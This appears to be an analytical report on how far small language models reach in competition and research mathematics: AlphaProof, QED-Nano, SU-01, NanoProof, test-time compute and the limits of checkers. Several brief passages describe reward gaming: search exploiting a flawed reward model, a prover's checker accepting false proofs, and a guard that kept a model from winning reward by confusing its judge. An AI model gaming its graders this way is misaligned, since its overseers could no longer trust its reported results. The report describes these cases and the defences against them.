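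The library can be as large as necessary without the model needing more parameters. Our 4-billion-parameter model would need about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP to read ten theorem statements of 200 tokens each, a fifth of what it would need to write a 10,000-token attempt. In Lean, a model can also search Mathlib, and the checker will reject any use of a theorem whose conditions don't hold.

The main objection, which Goedecke also raises, is that reasoning itself may need a lot of background knowledge. A model can't search for work in a field that doesn't come up in its reasoning. For example, in 1972 the number theorist Hugh Montgomery told the physicist Freeman Dyson about a formula for the spacing of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Dyson recognised it from the study of random matrices, which physicists used to model atomic nuclei. Searching for papers on prime numbers would probably not have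 led Montgomery to random matrices. A search engine that compares formulas might have, but only if the two fields wrote the formula in similar ways.

Storage alone doesn't rule out this kind of recognition in a small model. A rough guide to 50,000 mathematical topics, with 1,000 bits on each, would take up less than 1 per cent of the 8 billion bits. Learning to connect a topic with a problem that doesn't mention it is harder. o3-mini could often make such connections, but several of the mathematicians thought it couldn't use what it knew in a new way. Much larger models have had similar trouble. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found that xAI's model was useful for searching the literature but still tended to rely on background knowledge and long calculations.

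## How far have small models got in competition mathematics?

The best small model reported so far has solved five of the six problems from a recent International Mathematical Olympiad. However, all of the strongest small models have had help from larger ones, and it is often hard to tell how much of the result is their own. Solving an Olympiad problem does not meet even the lowest standard for research-level work, because the problem has a known solution that a gifted school pupil can find in hours.

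Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest thing to a direct test of the fixed-size reading. Its network is small, and its developers used an enormous amount of compute to train it and to run it on hard problems. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that year's six IMO problems, the level of a silver medallist.

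### A small network and a large search

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaProof works. The network has 3 billion parameters, according to the paper's supplement, though some secondary accounts wrongly report 30 billion.

AlphaProof isn't a reasoning model in the strict sense, because it doesn't write out its reasoning in prose. Its network reads the current state of an unfinished Lean proof (the assumptions so far and the remaining goals), suggests next steps, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, drops those that Lean rejects, and explores promising branches more.

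Some steps split a goal into parts. For example, proving that n² is odd exactly when n is odd requires proving both directions. If one direction looks three steps from completion and the other eight, the search treats the whole goal as eight steps away and favours the harder direction. An approach that can't work therefore tends to fail early, before the search has done much work on the easier part.

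The system reached its final form in five stages:

1. The network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, in roughly 50 passes.
2. It learned to imitate people's proofs in Lean, from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib of a proof state and the step that came next. This took about 10 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one day's work by one of Google's AI chips).
3. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google language model, translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, often in several versions. This took about 100,000 TPU-days.
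4. In the main RL stage, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from every success that Lean confirmed. This took about 80,000 TPU-days.
5. For a particularly hard problem, AlphaProof trained further on variants of that one problem, using up to 500 TPU-days per problem on average.

In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) add up the compute for the last four stages, with a test of 244 problems, and get about 302,000 TPU-days, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips always ran at full speed. About 40 per cent of that goes to the test problems, at 500 TPU-days each. The total leaves out the first stage, although they describe the 10 TPU-days for imitating Mathlib as base training.

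AlphaProof's pre-training used much less compute than its RL. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, pre-training took at most about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, while 80,000 TPU-days of RL come to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed. Even if the chips ran at only a quarter of that speed, RL used about six times as much compute as pre-training. For R1, Epoch AI put that ratio at about a fifth. AlphaProof is therefore probably one of the most thorough tests of what RL compute can do for a small model.

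### Practice problems that nobody had to check

Many of the 80 million translations were wrong. On 50 representative IMO problems, Gemini's first translation was right 60 per cent of the time overall, 81 per cent for algebra and 33 per cent for combinatorics (counting and arrangement). These errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The translation must be faithful only when someone wants that particular problem solved.

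AlphaProof also had a way to find its first proofs of hard statements. The training system gave priority to statements that AlphaProof had proved in some recent attempts but not others. A statement it had repeatedly failed to settle got a tenth of that priority, and one it had mastered got a thousandth. After each failure, the system also allowed a larger search on the next attempt, from 250 rounds up to 16,000. Such a search can find proofs that the network would almost never write in a single attempt, and the network then learns from them.

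By the end of RL, AlphaProof could solve about 30 per cent of past IMO problems with 300 rounds of search. Earlier versions of the network couldn't reach that rate even with vastly more search. This is evidence against the view that RL only makes existing successes more frequent.

### What more compute bought

Hubert and colleagues tested the finished system on 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, a competition for American undergraduates. The table shows the average compute per problem, which was used for searching in the first two rows and for training on variants in the last two.

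| Compute per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved | IMO combinatorics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% | 20.3% |

From the top row to the bottom, compute grows 360,000-fold and the IMO score rises by 25 points, or about 4.5 points for each tenfold increase. The gains show no sign of stopping, which favours the fixed-size reading. But if the trend continued, solving 90 per cent of the IMO problems would take another seven tenfold increases, to 5 billion TPU-days per problem, which is some 60,000 times the compute of the whole RL stage.

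AlphaProof's success rate varied widely by subject. With 500 TPU-days, it solved 73 per cent of the algebra problems and 76 per cent of the number theory problems, but only 20 per cent of the combinatorics problems. Gemini translated combinatorics problems into Lean badly, so AlphaProof probably had fewer sensible ones to practise on, and such problems are often awkward to state in Lean at all. The weak combinatorics result may therefore not be due to the network's size.

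The same weakness showed at the 2024 IMO. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, but couldn't translate one of the two combinatorics problems on the first day. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. It proved the other three, including one that only five contestants solved, after training on variants of each for two or three days. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all of AlphaProof's solutions full marks.

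### How much of the work did Gemini do?

Besides translating problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed answers to some of them. Some IMO problems, such as "find all functions such that…", require an answer as well as a proof, and AlphaProof can only prove or disprove a definite statement. Gemini therefore generated 500 candidate answers for each such problem, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99 per cent of the wrong answers to one problem and 98 per cent of those to another. For the hardest problem it disproved only 7 per cent. Finding the answer can be a substantial part of solving such a problem, and here the large model supplied it, though without identifying which of the 500 candidates was correct.

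Gemini also generated most of the variants for test-time training. Starting from 791 examples of a problem paired with a variant, it produced simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and likely intermediate steps, and then variants of the most promising variants. Each target problem ended up with hundreds of thousands of variants. Most were probably of little use, but one could contain the lemma the proof depends on. In that case the idea would have come from Gemini, and AlphaProof would have identified it as useful and supplied the proof.

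AlphaProof's small network and search still found every formal proof themselves, without a larger model's proofs to imitate. AlphaProof is therefore much better evidence of what RL can teach a small network than a model trained on another model's solutions. But the compute was combined with help from a larger model, so the experiment doesn't show how well a 3-billion-parameter network would have done alone.

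### Proofs in ordinary language

Two models from 2026 write proofs in prose, as a contestant would, without Lean. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in three stages, starting from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

Qu and colleagues first trained the small model to reproduce 7,500 solutions to about 4,300 problems, written by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model specialised in Olympiad mathematics. They kept solutions with errors because the small model might learn how to write a proof even from a wrong one.

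Qu and colleagues then trained the model with RL, using a marking scheme for each problem instead of a stored answer. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes, and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, marked each attempt out of 7. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a certain sequence stays bounded and 2 for showing that it eventually repeats. The model being trained could therefore earn partial credit for a failed proof. They also removed problems on which no attempt succeeded, so the rest were at least partly within the model's reach.

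The final stage trained the model to work on a problem over many rounds. In each round, the model wrote a stretch of reasoning and a summariser condensed the progress so far. The model then continued from the problem and the summary. This kept each stretch short, which avoided the instability of training directly on extremely long attempts. The resulting model did about as well in a single round as one trained with ordinary RL, but it gained more from additional rounds.

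The table below shows QED-Nano's scores on three sets of Olympiad-level problems. The last column gives the scores for a program that calls the model repeatedly on the same problem.

| Test | Single attempt | Up to 2 million tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench (full proofs) | 40% | 57% |
| ProofBench (full proofs) | 45% | 63% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) | 68% | 77% |

With the extra tokens, its score on IMO-ProofBench came close to that of Gemini 3 Pro, which had written its marking schemes. Averaged over the three tests, even its single attempts scored higher than those of Nomos-1, a 30-billion-parameter model trained for the same kind of proof.

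SU-01 is the larger of the two models. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, built it from an existing reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active. It therefore needs a lot of storage for a small model but little compute to run. In single attempts, SU-01 scored 21 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO and 15 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), enough for bronze in both.

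SU-01 did much better when it could check and rewrite its work. It drafted a proof, listed the errors, repaired them and checked again. A proof counted as finished only after passing five checks in a row. Human experts marked the results, and SU-01 scored 35 points on both the IMO and the USAMO. That score equaled the gold-medal line at the IMO and was 10 points above it at the USAMO, where the best of 340 human contestants also scored 35.

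The USAMO result is more convincing than the IMO result because the exam was much newer. The 2025 IMO problems had been public for months when Li and colleagues published, and some of their training data came from forums where people discuss such problems, although they removed any overlap they found with the tests. However, a single exam has only six problems, and SU-01 had far more attempts at each than a contestant could.

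SU-01 is good at turning a problem into algebra. It solved one USAMO geometry problem with complex numbers, where most people would look for angles and extra lines. Its two failures, like AlphaProof's, involved combinatorics. On an IMO problem, it rearranged the columns of a grid in a way the problem didn't permit, and on a USAMO problem, it left gaps in an argument about a strategy. Li and colleagues concluded that the model is less reliable when a proof depends on preserving a combinatorial structure. SU-01 never used Lean, so the difficulty of translating into Lean can't explain this weakness.

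### Right answers without proofs

Many small models score high on tests that check only the final answer, but these scores are weak evidence of whether the models can prove anything. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, got 78 per cent of the final answers right on AnswerBench but scored only 23 per cent for complete proofs on ProofBench. SU-01 scored almost the same on AnswerBench and 58 per cent on ProofBench. The mathematicians who read o3-mini's reasoning had also noticed that it tended to guess a pattern and never prove it.

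For research, the relevant score is the one for proofs, and a model that has improved from 60 to 80 per cent on final answers may have barely improved at proofs. Training on answers can still help with proofs, as the separate stages of SU-01's training show.

### Where the ability came from

Li and colleagues tested the model after each stage, which makes it possible to separate the effects of imitation and RL, at least roughly:

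| Stage | AnswerBench | ProofBench, basic | ProofBench, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| Imitating a larger model | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| RL on final answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| RL on whole proofs | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |
| Repeated checking and repair | – | 91.0% | 49.5% |

The imitation stage used 338,000 examples written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a much larger model, including solutions, checks of those solutions and repairs. Training on them made the small model worse at finding answers but much better at writing proofs. RL on final answers then restored its ability to find answers and also improved its proofs, even though the proofs did not affect the reward. In the last stage, DeepSeekMath-V2 judged whole proofs, and nearly all of the resulting improvement was on the advanced problems.

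On those advanced problems, imitation added about 9 points and the two RL stages added about 23. RL might have added less without imitation, which had already taught the model to write and check proofs.

SU-01 can't have learned much mathematics directly from the judge in the last stage. The judge scored each attempt 1 or 0, so 104 training steps with about 1,000 attempts each provided only about 13 kilobytes of feedback. The examples in the imitation stage were up to 8,000 tokens each and contained far more data in total. If the model learned new theorems or techniques from a larger one, it most likely learned them in that stage and learned when to use them through RL.

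SU-01 nevertheless beat its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, on the advanced problems, scoring 38.1 per cent in single attempts against 34.3 per cent. The gap is small, but it shows that a small model can surpass its teacher. Imitation alone may not be enough to do this. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025), supervised training on reasoning traces stalled on the hardest problems.

SU-01 and QED-Nano are strong evidence for one part of the fixed-size reading, that a small network is big enough for Olympiad mathematics. Distillation doesn't weaken this evidence, because the claim doesn't depend on how the network acquired the skill. The two models give little support to the other part, that compute alone would have produced the skill, because their budgets, like that of the model in *s1*, leave out the teachers' compute.

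### What a small budget buys

NanoProof shows how much of AlphaProof's approach still works on a very small budget. Kripner and Straka followed the same plan to build a 1-billion-parameter network from scratch, without training it on a larger model's proofs. They pre-trained it on 10 billion tokens of mathematics and code, trained it on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and then ran RL for 45 hours on four AMD accelerators. Including the final test but not the preliminary experiments, the project took about 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/63,000 of the total they give for AlphaProof.

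NanoProof proved 50.8 per cent of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of formal problems that range from school exercises to Olympiad questions, within 16 attempts. HyperTree Proof Search, a system of the same type from 2022, had reached 41 per cent with about 90 times as much compute. Better methods and data have therefore greatly reduced the compute needed for this level of performance, without requiring a large network.

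But NanoProof is still weak at competition mathematics. AlphaProof solved 96 per cent of the same set with 2 TPU-minutes of search per problem, and Kripner and Straka say NanoProof isn't good enough for IMO or Putnam problems. Their comparison also omits some costs. NanoProof was trained on about 97,000 statements that another project had machine-translated into Lean, and nobody has published what that translation cost.

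Size can't explain most of the gap between NanoProof and AlphaProof, which has only three times as many parameters but had far more training. Provers built on existing language models fall between the two. BFS-Prover-V2 solves 82.4 per cent of miniF2F with 7 billion parameters and 86.1 per cent with 32 billion, so more than quadrupling the size adds less than 4 points. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version started from a Qwen model whose pre-training alone used about 2,000 times NanoProof's entire compute budget.

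Kripner and Straka also found a fault in NanoProof's checker. The program that connected it to Lean didn't at first pass every step to the kernel, and it accepted 12 false proofs produced by the search. They fixed the fault and verified the final proofs with Lean directly. Li and colleagues took a similar precaution with their judge, replacing garbled or repetitive answers before they were graded so that SU-01 couldn't earn rewards by confusing it.

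The table puts the four systems side by side. Their results come from different tests, so the last column isn't a ranking.

| Model | Parameters | Compute | Help from larger models | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 3 billion | 80,000 TPU-days of RL and 100,000 of translation, then up to 500 per problem | Gemini translated the practice problems, wrote variants and proposed answers | Silver-medal level at the 2024 IMO, with AlphaGeometry 2; 58% of past IMO problems without geometry |
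| QED-Nano | 4 billion | Imitation of 7,500 proofs, then RL; up to 2 million tokens per problem | DeepSeek-Math-V2 wrote proofs to imitate, Gemini 3 Pro wrote marking schemes and GPT-OSS-20B marked | 57% on IMO-ProofBench, or 40% in a single attempt |
| SU-01 | 30 billion (3 billion active) | Imitation on 8 GPUs, then 200 steps of RL on 64 GPUs; many rounds of checking per problem | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale wrote solutions to imitate, and DeepSeekMath-V2 judged proofs | 35 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USAMO |
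| NanoProof | 1 billion | About 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in all | None for proofs; machine-translated practice problems from another project | 50.8% on miniF2F, below IMO level |

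## Can more compute at answering time make up for small size?

More compute at answering time can make up for small size on problems that the small model already solves sometimes, provided that a reliable checker picks out the correct solutions. On the hardest problems, extra compute at answering time has helped very little, and using that compute for a larger model has usually worked better.

### Four ways to use the compute

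The simplest way to use more compute at answering time is to let the model reason for longer, so that each new line can build on the earlier ones. This stops helping when the model stops producing new approaches. In *s1*, adding the word "Wait" raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 50 to 57 per cent, a difference of two problems. The gains had flattened by the sixth "Wait", and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into repetitive loops.

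Independent attempts explore a wider range of approaches, because a bad start to one attempt doesn't affect the others. Choosing among the results then requires a selection method, such as a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) or an exact checker like Lean.

A tree search makes that choice while the solutions are still incomplete. In beam search, for example, the model might write 16 versions of the first step. A reward model estimates how likely each is to lead to the right answer, and the search keeps the best four. The model then writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 again, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

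The fourth way is revision, in which the model reads its previous answer and tries to improve it.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model*, compared several of these methods on the MATH problems, using one of Google's PaLM 2 models. Beam search beat independent attempts when the budget was small, but often did worse as the budget approached 256 attempts, because the search began to exploit flaws in the reward model. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only a step or two long. During revision, the model turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones. Revision also still needed a vote or a reward model to choose among the versions.

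The best method depended on how hard the problem was for the model. Easy problems gained most from revision, because the first answer was usually nearly right, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and new attempts. Snell and colleagues could beat plain repeated attempts with as little as a quarter of the compute by choosing the method according to difficulty.

### What 10,000 attempts add

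Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated attempts on a much larger scale. They measured coverage, which is another name for pass@k, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves:

| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 0.16 billion parameters, on MATH | 0.27% | 57% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters, on programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% |
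| Pythia, up to 12 billion parameters, on programming contests | 0% | 0% |

The first row probably includes many lucky guesses, which are much rarer in programming. The Pythia models never solved a programming problem, and Brown and colleagues suspected this was because they had seen less code in training.

Coverage often followed a simple curve:

log c ≈ a · kᵇ

Here c is the coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are fitted constants, both negative. If a is −3 and b is −0.3, coverage is 5 per cent with one attempt, 22 per cent with ten, 47 per cent with 100, 69 per cent with 1,000 and 83 per cent with 10,000. The chance of failing every attempt at any single problem falls much faster than this, but the average over a test falls slowly because some problems have tiny success rates. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues used the spread of success rates to forecast the curve with 100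 to 10,000 times less compute in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* A developer could use fairly little compute to estimate whether many more attempts were worth running, at least for problems with some successes to measure.

Models from the same family had coverage curves of about the same shape. The smaller model needed a roughly constant multiple of the larger one's attempts to reach the same coverage, so it uses less compute overall only if the saving on each attempt outweighs the extra attempts. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters uses about a ninth of the compute per token of the 70-billion version. With the same total compute, the smaller model had higher coverage on primary-school problems, MATH and formal proofs in Lean, but the larger model almost always did better on programming contests.

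FLOP counts alone don't determine price. Many attempts at one problem can be cheaper than the same number of separate requests, because the attempts can share the work of processing the problem statement and keep the chips fully occupied. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) likewise argues that the method that uses compute most efficiently in theory may not be the best for a real system.

### Trading attempts for parameters

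Snell and colleagues also compared their model, with extra test-time compute, to one about 14 times larger. To make the comparison fair, they worked out how much extra text the smaller model could generate before its total compute matched the larger one's. Since training takes about three times as much compute per token as generation, a model that is M times smaller can multiply its generation by:

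M + 3(M − 1) · (pre-training tokens / generated tokens)

The generated tokens are all those the larger model would produce in use. For M = 14, the three cases in the experiment give these allowances:

| Generated tokens per pre-training token | Generation allowed for the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times as much |
| 0.79 | 63 times as much |
| 22 | 16 times as much |

A small model takes much less compute to train, and if it answers few questions, the saved compute can go towards answering them. With heavy use, training compute hardly matters, and the allowance falls towards 14.

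Extra test-time compute was generally a better use of compute than a larger model on easy and intermediate problems, or with light use, but the larger model generally did better on hard problems, or with heavy use. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 attempts. No search method made much progress on the hardest group.

Even this comparison is set up in the small model's favour. The larger model answered each question once, with no extra reasoning or attempts, and the comparison counted all of its pre-training compute. A mathematician who rents an existing large model pays for its training only through the rental price.

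Later results look much better for small models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, and that a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and R1 on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The small models used the search method that suited each case. However, these parameter counts include only the models that wrote the solutions. The comparison should also include the parameters and compute of the reward models that helped select solutions. Both tests are far below research level.

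### Why longer problems favour larger models

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured how model size affects performance as problems get longer. They tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all distilled from R1. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and finding the number at a given position in a list. The problems had from 2 to 500 items, with 100 problems of each length.

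For each model, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with length:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · e^(−n/ν)

- n is the number of items.
- p₀ is the success rate for a hypothetical problem of length zero.
- p∞ is the rate that remains for extremely long problems, for example from guessing.
- ν is the length over which the rest of the success rate falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value.

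In the addition task, ν grew from 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. Doubling the parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so it grew less than proportionally with model size. When the models were right, the length of their reasoning showed no consistent relation to their size.

Laber and colleagues didn't test repeated attempts, but their figures show what repeated attempts would have to overcome. Suppose that p₀ is 100 per cent, p∞ is zero, attempts are independent and all take equally many tokens, and a perfect checker recognises the right sum. An attempt by the smallest model then costs a 47th as much as one by the largest:

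| Numbers to add | Success rate, 1.5 billion | Success rate, 70 billion | Small model's compute per success, relative to the large model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3% | 76% | 0.7 times |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% | 24 times |
| 300 | 0.001% | 44% | 810 times |

The saving on each attempt is fixed, while the number of attempts needed grows exponentially. Beyond about 110 numbers, the larger model is cheaper.

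Splitting the problem changes this, as checking a proof step by step does. If the small model adds the 300 numbers in 30 groups of ten, and a checker confirms each subtotal, it needs about 44 short attempts to get all the subtotals right, plus a few more to add them together.

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to translate research proofs into Lean. One AI agent (a model that acts through tools) divides the proof into lemmas, and other agents prove each lemma once its prerequisites are finished. Every change has to pass an automatic check. The system formalised all seven target theorems from two papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős, with 258 lemmas and theorems in total. A commercial system with a single agent failed on both papers after tens of hours. But the agents in *LeanMarathon* had an existing proof to divide, and finding a useful division may be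 most of the work in solving an open problem.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Brown and colleagues found that the share of MATH problems the 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved at least once rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. But when they used a majority vote or a reward model to pick the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent, so both methods often missed correct answers that the model had produced.

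Voting fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. In the coat problem, if a model gives the correct answer of £100 in two attempts out of eight and £96 in the other six, a thousand attempts will make £96 even more likely to win. A test usually mixes such problems with easier ones, so the overall score can rise and then fall as votes are added, according to earlier work that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes.

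A checker that examines each attempt can find a rare success, but even a low error rate can bury it among false proofs, as it would in RL. Suppose a small model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, and the checker accepts every correct proof but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts it accepts the one correct proof and about 100 false ones. A million attempts give about 100 correct proofs and 10,000 false ones, so the number of false proofs grows with the compute and the proportions stay the same. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of accepted attempts that are false:

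false share = (1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q)

If a model solves a problem in 1 of every 10,000 attempts and a checker accepts 1 per cent of the wrong attempts, about 99 per cent of the accepted attempts will be wrong, even if the checker accepts every correct one.

If the user accepts the first proof that passes, accuracy can't exceed the share of passing proofs that are correct, whatever the compute budget. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit on two sets of programming exercises whose tests missed some errors. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed, so no number of attempts could bring a weak model up to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

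Checking several times helps if the errors are independent. In the example, a second check would leave about one false proof for each correct one, and a third would leave about one for every 100 correct ones. In practice, a checker that wrongly accepts an argument once may well accept it again. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) accepts a proof only if every run of its checker does, so adding runs also rejects more correct proofs. If each run independently rejects 10 per cent of correct proofs, three runs reject 27 per cent. That loss may still be acceptable for a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. According to work cited in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), combining several weak checkers also closes part of the gap.

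Informal checking is less reliable for harder mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that models still reached some correct answers through faulty reasoning however many attempts they made, and that this was more common on harder tests. By contrast, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached correct answers to primary-school problems and found the reasoning sound in more than 90 per cent of them.

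Lean rejects faulty proofs, which is partly why AlphaProof could keep gaining from huge amounts of test-time compute.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is a test of how far extra compute at answering time can go towards research when the checker works in ordinary language. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, which is built on Gemini Deep Think, a frontier system and not a small one.

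The researchers first tested Deep Think alone. It explores several ideas in parallel, so they could vary the compute used for each answer. They measured its accuracy at different levels of compute on 30 Olympiad-level proof problems and on their own set of PhD-level exercises, with human experts grading the answers. On the Olympiad problems, accuracy rose substantially over several orders of magnitude of compute and then flattened. Accuracy on the PhD-level exercises followed a similar curve but was much lower. The claim that test-time scaling extends beyond Olympiad problems is based on these PhD-level results, which come from a single run per exercise at each level of compute and don't cover open questions.

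A version of Deep Think from January 2026 matched the earlier model's Olympiad results with about a hundredth of the test-time compute. But experts found that mistakes and invented results still limited the model in long arguments. The project concluded that more test-time compute alone would not be enough for research.

Aletheia divides the work among a generator, a verifier and a reviser, which continue until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. It can also search the web. Using the same underlying model as Deep Think, it scored higher at every level of compute tested. It answered fewer than 60 per cent of the PhD-level exercises and admitted failure on the rest, which saves users a lot of checking. More than 82 per cent of the answers it gave were right.

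In December 2025, the project ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. The verifier let through 212 candidate solutions, and mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200:

| Verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a reading Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and answered the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

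About 14 candidates were useless for every useful one, even after the verifier had removed most of the 700. Lean would have rejected the flawed proofs, but it would have accepted the 50 proofs of the wrong statement if someone had formalised that statement.

Of the 13 useful answers, five identified solutions already in the literature, four rediscovered existing solutions, and four gave new solutions to all or part of a problem. The four new solutions barely meet the second bar for research. The project's experts judged that none of them amounted to a research paper, and thought that many of the open problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The underlying model was substantially weaker than the January version, so the success rate may have improved since.

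Aletheia's most substantial result without human help was a general formula for certain constants in arithmetic geometry, which mathematicians had calculated only in some cases. It used methods from another field. Deep Think failed on the same questions with a comparable amount of compute, so the way a system organises its attempts can matter as much as their number. Such successes were rare, and the AI made no progress on its own on most of the research problems in the wider project.

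### When the small model is cheaper

The average cost of one confirmed success is:

(cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / success rate

An attempt by a model with a trillion active parameters takes 250 times as much compute as an equally long attempt by our 4-billion-parameter model. If checking attempts takes almost no compute, the small model uses less compute per success as long as its success rate is more than 1/250 of the large model's. If the large model succeeds half the time, the small one only has to succeed more than once in 500 attempts.

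If the large model has to check every attempt, each check may use about as much compute as one of its own attempts. Producing and checking a proof then takes half as much compute when the small model writes the proof, so the small model must succeed at least half as often as the large model to be worth using. Having experts check the proofs would reduce the small model's advantage even further, because their time costs the same whichever model wrote the proof.

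The small model therefore does best on a problem that has a correct Lean statement, short parts that Lean can check separately, and a reasonable chance of success on each part. A single unfamiliar step can undo this advantage. If the small model finds that step once in a billion attempts and the large one finds it once in a thousand, the small model needs 4,000 times as much compute to find it, even if checking takes none.

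## How do small models perform on research problems?

Small models do fairly well on collections of statements that already have proofs, and much worse on open conjectures. In the main tests of 2026, large or undisclosed models settled all the open conjectures, in one case with help from a 3-billion-parameter prover. Small models have had more success with open problems where the task is to find an object, such as a function or an arrangement of circles, that beats the best one known. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on published results of this kind by training while it searched.

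### A "solved" set that is only half research

*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean. It includes 1,642 open conjectures and 2,923 research results that already have a proof in ordinary language. The other 2,994 are supporting statements, such as textbook theorems and quick checks that a new definition works as intended. Most of the collection is number theory and combinatorics, and its largest source is the list of problems posed by Paul Erdős.

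The collection has two fixed sets of 100 statements for comparing systems. The open set is a random sample of the open conjectures. The "solved" set is a random sample of everything else, so only 50 of its statements are research results. Another 34 are checks on definitions, 9 are basic facts about new definitions and 7 come from textbooks. A system scores a point when Lean's kernel accepts its proof:

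| System | Parameters | Solved set |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 1,000 search steps | 3 billion | 43.1% |
| AlphaProof, 16,000 search steps | 3 billion | 48.7% |
| Leanstral 1.5, with Lean | 6 billion active | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one answer without Lean | undisclosed | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, one answer without Lean | undisclosed | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, with Lean | undisclosed | 68% |
| AlphaProof Nexus (Gemini 3.1 Pro with AlphaProof) | undisclosed | 66% |

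Leanstral is an open model that the French company Mistral built for writing Lean. Leanstral 1.5 is cheap to run, but it probably isn't small in the sense used here, because the first version had about 120 billion parameters in total. AlphaProof is the only system in the table that is certainly small.

AlphaProof did better than the frontier models that had to write a whole proof without running Lean, but the comparison is uneven because AlphaProof checks every step with Lean as it searches. When Opus 5 could also use Lean, it proved 68 per cent of the statements.

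Half the set is easy enough that a system could score 48.7 per cent without proving any research results. Opus 5 must have proved at least 18 research results, even if it also proved all 50 supporting statements.

The research results are a weak test of discovery because their proofs are published and may be in a model's training data. Proving one in Lean shows that a system can formalise known mathematics, and perhaps reconstruct parts of an argument it has partly memorised, but not that it could have discovered the argument itself. The set therefore doesn't meet even the first bar for research-level work, which requires problems with unpublished solutions.

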